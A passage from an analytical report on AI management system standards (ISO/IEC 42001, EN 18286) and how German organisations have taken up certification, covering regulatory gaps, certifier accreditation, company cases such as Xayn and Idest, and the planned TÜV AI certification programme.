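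The annex lists no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the draft's strategy for regulatory compliance or for its whole clause on operation and control, which covers suppliers, changes to systems, monitoring after sale and incidents. The annex also compares only headings. It pairs the draft's clause on product realisation with the clause on operation in ISO/IEC 42001, yet Naderi and colleagues consider product-level controls the weakest area of overlap. A firm that used the annex as a checklist would underestimate the work needed on those controls.

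### The example firm and its customers

If the example firm is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, it can reuse its assigned responsibilities, competence records, management reviews and corrective actions with modest changes. Its career-gap test counts towards the testing duty, but the firm must also test whether the software is accurate, robust and open to human oversight. Its minimum requirements for hiring data count towards the data duty, but the firm must also have procedures for storing, labelling and deleting data.

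The firm has noted the Act as an external issue, but it has no written compliance strategy setting out how the software will meet each requirement. Its monitoring is also too passive. The online form collects reports only from people who suspect that something is wrong, so the firm would have to gather information from employers systematically. If only an employer can observe a problem, the firm may need to put monitoring tasks in the instructions for use. It should also plan for losing access to the language model it buys from another company, since Article 17 includes security of supply.

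The clearest gap is in incident handling. After the rushed update that pushed returning parents down the lists, the firm told employers but no authority, and ISO/IEC 42001 did not require it to do more. Under the AI Act, a malfunction that infringes legal duties protecting fundamental rights is a serious incident, and a ranking that disadvantages parents could well qualify. The firm would then have to investigate whether the software caused the infringement and report the incident within 15 days, with a provisional report if necessary. It would also need a procedure for employers to report such cases and suspend use of the software.

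CEN-CENELEC's draft also recommends consulting people whose rights a system may affect. In its example of recruitment software, it describes consulting workers and their representatives as essential. Those consulted might have brought up career gaps even if nobody at the firm had thought of them.

The firm does not need an outside certificate to comply with Article 17. adamleonsmith notes that providers of most high-risk systems assess their own conformity, and that outside assessment of the quality management system applies to certain biometric systems. Naderi and colleagues, in a slide, extend third-party assessment to any provider or deployer of high-risk AI. That is too broad, and BSI sells assessments. The firm could skip EN 18286 and extend its ISO/IEC 42001 system to cover all 13 elements, but it would then have no presumption of conformity.

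An employer that only uses the ranking software is a deployer, and Article 17 does not apply to it. The Act gives deployers other duties but does not require them to have a quality management system of this kind. ISO/IEC 42001 may suit such an employer better than EN 18286, because it also covers organisations that only use AI. If the employer develops its own ranking tool for internal use, it becomes a provider and Article 17 applies.

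Providers of AI that is not high-risk have no Article 17 duty either. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess such a provider against about 47 percent of the clauses in EN 18286, and another 37 percent after reinterpreting them. The auditor would have nothing to assess in the remaining 16 percent, the regulatory core.

### German involvement in EN 18286

Germany had a more visible role in EN 18286 than in ISO/IEC 42001. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Christian Grafenauer, from Germany, as convenor in its entry for EN 18286. A convenor leads a group of experts but does not decide the text alone. StandICT.eu does not name the group, which may be JTC 21's second working group, which Naderi and colleagues name as the source of the standard, or a smaller team within it. DLA Piper reports that the project editor for ISO/IEC 42001 came from Ireland's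 national committee, which is further evidence against a leading German role in that text.

KAN, the German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, presents the shared interests of employers, employees, the federal and state governments and the statutory accident insurers to DIN. In KAN's *Eckpunkte des Arbeitsschutzes zur KI-Normung* (2025), these groups insist that risk management for AI should protect safety, health and fundamental rights, as manufacturers already do when they assess the risks of machines. They reject the approach of ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that focuses on risks to organisations. KAN argues that an organisation may take a risk in the hope of gaining something, but a safety risk has only negative effects, which fall on individuals or groups.

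KAN does not mention ISO/IEC 42001, and its objection applies only partly to that standard, which also requires an impact assessment for people and society. The definition of risk in EN 18286 is much closer to what KAN wants. This doesn't show that KAN influenced the definition, since the project had started seven months before KAN published its position and the draft took the definition from prEN 18228.

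KAN also wants standards for the AI Act to address providers first and to cover deployers only within the Act's narrow limits. Its reason is that employers are responsible for safety at work, which in Germany is mainly a matter for state rules and the accident insurers. EN 18286 largely follows this division because its requirements apply to the provider, even where the provider depends on an employer to report problems.

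## How German organisations have taken up the standard

A German organisation can take up ISO/IEC 42001 to four different degrees:

- It can use the standard as a guide, in full or in part.
- It can declare that it meets all the requirements, without anyone outside checking.
- It can obtain certification, which is an outside body's written confirmation, after an audit, that it meets the standard.
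- It can obtain that certification from a body with accreditation, which means that an authorised body has confirmed the certifier's competence.

TÜV NORD's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* notes that certification is voluntary. Even an accredited certificate creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Organisations that use the standard only as a guide leave little public record of it, so most evidence on uptake in Germany concerns certificates.

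Some certificates come from bodies that are not accredited for the standard. DQS, a certification company based in Frankfurt, began selling ISO/IEC 42001 certification in April 2025, ten months before it announced its accreditation for the standard. The British accreditation body UKAS says accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. Customers who accept an unaccredited certificate have only the certifier's own assurance of these qualities.

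### The audit cycle and the scope

According to DQS's *The first internationally recognized AI management system*, an organisation applies for certification, receives a quotation and can choose a gap analysis to find weaknesses before the formal audit. In stage 1, the auditors examine the documentation and judge whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, they visit and check whether it meets the requirements. If it passes, it gets the certificate. Surveillance audits follow, and the organisation needs recertification after three years. At TÜV NORD, at least two people take part in the decision to issue a certificate.

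For the example firm, stage 1 would cover documents such as its risk criteria and statement of applicability. In stage 2, an auditor might ask for the career-gap results of the latest release and talk to the developer who ran the test. The auditor would check the firm's testing but would not test the software independently.

The scope of a certificate, which for the example firm excludes the marketing chatbot, also affects the price. DQS says the cost depends partly on the scale of AI use and the number of processes covered, so a narrow scope is likely to be cheaper. Announcements often leave out the scope, so a customer should ask for the certificate itself.

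### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use it as a criterion when assessing these bodies.

One requirement bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and from acting as a client's external data protection officer. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from an Indian accreditation board, reproduces the wording. Without this rule, a certifier could end up auditing its own advice. A more basic conflict of interest remains, because the organisation chooses and pays its certifier.

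The earliest certificates predate ISO/IEC 42006. In 2026, DQS still described its accreditation as based on ISO/IEC 17021 and did not mention ISO/IEC 42006, so customers may want to ask whether a certifier meets the newer standard. The German edition of ISO/IEC 42006 is still a draft, dated August 2026 and assigned to Wei Wei's working group (DIN, 2026).

### German certifiers, foreign accreditation

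TÜV NORD, DEKRA and DQS all offer ISO/IEC 42001 certification in Germany. TÜV NORD is one of several separate German testing companies that share the TÜV name. The Swiss company SGS also certifies German customers. Four German groups have announced accreditations for the standard, all from foreign bodies, in DEKRA's *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) and in notices from TÜV Rheinland (2026), TÜV NORD (2026) and DQS (2026):

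| Group | Accreditation body | Date | Company named as holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEKRA | ANAB (United States) | Announced 4 November 2025 | DEKRA Certification, Inc. |
| TÜV Rheinland | ISMS-AC (Japan) | In effect from 14 January 2026 | TÜV Rheinland Japan |
| TÜV NORD | UKAS (United Kingdom) and RvA (Netherlands) | Presented 30 January 2026 | None beyond the group |
| DQS | ANAB (United States) | Announced 26 February 2026 | DQS Inc. |

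TÜV Rheinland's accreditation covers its Japanese company and has little bearing on Germany. The last column also matters for the other groups, because the company that sells an audit in Germany may not be the one that holds the accreditation. Foreign accreditation is not inferior in itself. DQS notes that ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, whose framework provides international recognition for certificates issued under ANAB accreditation.

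German certifiers probably could not get accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in time from DAkkS, the country's only accreditation body, and perhaps still cannot. DAkkS's *Certification bodies for management systems* says that it accredits these bodies under ISO/IEC 17021-1, but it is unclear whether this now includes accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. *Standortfaktor Akkreditierung*, an October 2025 position paper from TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies, complained that DAkkS had no transition rules for assessments under new standards and gave ISO/IEC 42001 as its example. DAkkS reports that it helped to write ISO/IEC 42006 but does not mention accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. TÜV NORD names DAkkS as a partner but obtained both its accreditations elsewhere. None of these organisations gives a start date for DAkkS accreditation under the standard.

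TÜV-Verband also complains that accreditation by DAkkS sometimes takes more than 24 months from application to certificate, and it wants a legal limit of nine months. It acknowledges that DAkkS has started to shorten the process. DAkkS can handle a new edition of an established standard fairly quickly. In August 2026 it accredited DQS for the new edition of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, although DQS's American office already had accreditation from ANAB by then.

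The association has an interest here, since its members need accreditation and would benefit from faster and lighter procedures. It objects, for instance, to a DAkkS rule that auditors must know at least as much as is usual in the client's line of business. The rule has some merit for AI, because an auditor who knows much less about machine learning than the example firm's developers could hardly judge whether their career-gap test makes sense.

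### Xayn and Idest

On 2 June 2025, SGS announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Xayn, a Berlin start-up. Xayn develops Noxtua, an AI system that helps lawyers research, analyse and draft legal documents. In SGS's *Xayn is the First German Company to Receive ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2025), Xayn's chief executive, Leif-Nissen Lundbæk, says that being the first German company to meet the standard shows its commitment to responsible AI. SGS does not state the certificate's scope or name an accreditation body, so it is unclear whether the certificate covers all of Xayn's AI work or whether it is accredited.

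SGS does not explain how it established that Xayn was first, and other certifiers were already active. BSI (2024) announced its accreditation by the Dutch body RvA on 9 December 2024, almost six months earlier, and DQS had been selling certification since April. Either could have certified a German company without publicity. The claim may be true, but it is safer to call Xayn an early case than the first. Lundbæk's version goes further than SGS's headline, because a company can meet the standard without having a certificate.

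DQS describes its customer Idest, an IT consultancy in Eschborn, near Frankfurt, as one of the first organisations in the German-speaking region to obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from DQS. This claim doesn't take into account the customers of other certifiers. According to its newsroom (2026), DQS made the announcement between the accreditation in late February and 23 July 2026.

Idest does not develop the AI it uses. It first asked which AI tools its staff used, for what purpose and with what data, and recorded the answers in a register. It concluded that ChatGPT could cover its main uses, which were research, text analysis and writing proposals. It gave every employee a ChatGPT Business account, with a setting that keeps the company's data out of model training. Idest then added a policy, risk assessments, training and a process for incidents. It already had certified systems for quality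 and environmental management, and it passed the audit on its first attempt with no nonconformities.

Idest's managing directors say they adopted the standard because they wanted first-hand experience before advising customers on it, and because they had noticed that it was increasingly preferred or even required in tenders, especially in the public sector. They also say they were under no immediate pressure, so the tenders probably mattered for future business rather than for contracts that Idest was about to lose.

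The DQS auditor, Peter Mezger, called this "our first ISO/IEC 42001 audit". If he meant the first for DQS as a whole, the company may have waited quite a while for a customer after it started selling the service, which would suggest slow demand. But he may have meant only the first for a local team, and DQS does not say when the audit took place.

Xayn and Idest both obtained their certificates before the German edition came out, so neither needed it. Their certificates are also evidence of different things, because Xayn builds a specialised AI system for lawyers, while Idest manages its employees' use of a purchased chatbot. A customer who sees only "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" cannot tell whether a company builds AI or only uses it.

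### Why customers ask for certificates

Buyers of AI services usually cannot inspect the supplier's procedures. DQS says a certificate gives them outside evidence of these procedures and reduces the work of auditing suppliers. This claim is plausible and consistent with Idest's account of the tenders, but neither company names a tender or a contracting authority.

Certifiers also have a commercial reason to present certificates as necessary, as does Idest, which sells advice on the standard. DQS, which earns money from every audit, describes certification as becoming "an indispensable ticket to regulated markets" for many organisations. SGS writes that ISO/IEC 42001 ensures that AI systems are ethical and transparent and comply with data protection rules, which no management system standard can ensure. TÜV NORD, which sells the same service, states that a certificate does not automatically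 fulfil all legal requirements. Its statement deserves more weight because it makes the product less attractive. DEKRA's *ISO 42001 Certification* describes the service more narrowly, as an assessment of whether the management system meets the requirements and whether the organisation has clearly defined its risks, responsibilities and processes.

### No count of German certificates

No one seems to have published a count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in Germany. None of the certifiers' announcements gives a total, so the number could be a few dozen or several hundred.

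Company announcements can show that a particular organisation passed an audit, roughly when, and what reasons it gives. Counting them would give a minimum number of organisations that have been certified, but not a rate of uptake. The sample is also skewed towards companies that gain from publicity, such as Xayn, which sells an AI product, and Idest, which sells advice. A manufacturer that obtained a certificate because one customer insisted might never mention it. Companies also have little reason to announce failed audits or lapsed certificates. Xayn and Idest are both small technology firms, so they are a poor guide to what large companies or public authorities have done.

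### What companies wanted from AI certification

*KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, by Kutz, Göbels and colleagues at Fraunhofer, reports on eight interviews about companies' needs with experts from manufacturing, education, consultancies and business associations. The study was carried out in 2023, before ISO/IEC 42001 was available and while the AI Act was still a draft. The interviews covered AI certification in general, so they are evidence of what companies wanted, not of how they received this standard.

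The interviewees wanted certification to be feasible for companies of every size and to require only what is technically necessary. They wanted clear rules on when a company needs an outside audit and when it can assess itself. They also asked how long a certificate would last and which changes to a system would invalidate it. Finally, they wanted metrics that show when a system handles a risk well enough to be certified.

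ISO/IEC 42001 certification meets these wishes only in part. Certificates last three years, and Idest's case suggests that a small firm can manage the process. But the standard contains none of the metrics the interviewees asked for. Their question about changes to a system also has no direct answer, because the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI rather than a particular version of its software.

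Kutz and colleagues also report demands that certification bodies should not become a bottleneck and that requirements should be the same in every EU country. TÜV-Verband's later complaints about DAkkS concern both issues. *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt*, the association's June 2026 paper on EU product law, argues that identical rules do not create equal market access if accreditation is faster in some member states than in others.

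Most of the companies interviewed seemed poorly prepared for the AI Act. Few had expertise in both AI and certification, and in large companies the two were often in different departments. The researchers recommended different help depending on experience, such as basic training for companies that use no AI and expert conferences for those with several applications. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these problems were, but they help explain why consultancies such as Idest see a market.

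### Testing the AI system

The TÜV companies have developed a joint programme that certifies AI systems rather than organisations. TÜV-Verband announced it in September 2026 and said in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, published on 26 November, that regular operation will begin in 2027. A company will be able to show which quality and safety requirements its system meets in a specific use. For the example firm, that should mean a test of how the ranking software itself performs.

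The programme has three modules: AI Core Check, AI Risk Coverage and AI Assurance. Customers can choose each module separately, and the amount of evidence they need depends on the system's use and risk, according to *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, a version of the announcement in the trade magazine "manage it". The article does not describe the tests or any pass marks.

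Three organisations took part in the pilot: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, whose name refers to care work. Participation is not evidence that the police, a public body, have adopted ISO/IEC 42001. TÜV-Verband calls the pilot a success but gives no test results. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the final criteria will draw on the pilot, so they were apparently still open in late November.

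TÜV-Verband supports the launch with figures from the TÜV companies' own 2026 survey on AI. Of the respondents, 73 percent consider voluntary AI certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important, and 90 percent see risks in AI that nobody can currently assess. About 55 percent trust independent testing organisations to examine AI reliably, while only 6 percent trust the manufacturers to do so. The survey's sponsors sell independent testing, and the respondents were members of the public, who would not be paying for it. TÜV-Verband's September announcement, *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*, put the share who fear incalculable risks at 79 percent. The two figures may come from different questions or different surveys, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

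Other German schemes assess AI systems, though not high-risk ones like the ranking software. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (November 2025) presented a quality standard and an online testing portal from the national project MISSION KI for systems below the high-risk threshold. TÜV SÜD has its own mark for low-risk AI. Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* lists energy-saving automatic sliding doors and driverless transport vehicles in warehouses as the first uses.

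Because there are several schemes, buyers have to find out what each one tests. SC 42 is preparing ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on designing schemes for assessing AI systems. Susanne Kuch of DAkkS manages the project. DAkkS expects the standard to be published in late 2027, the year the TÜV programme is due to start.
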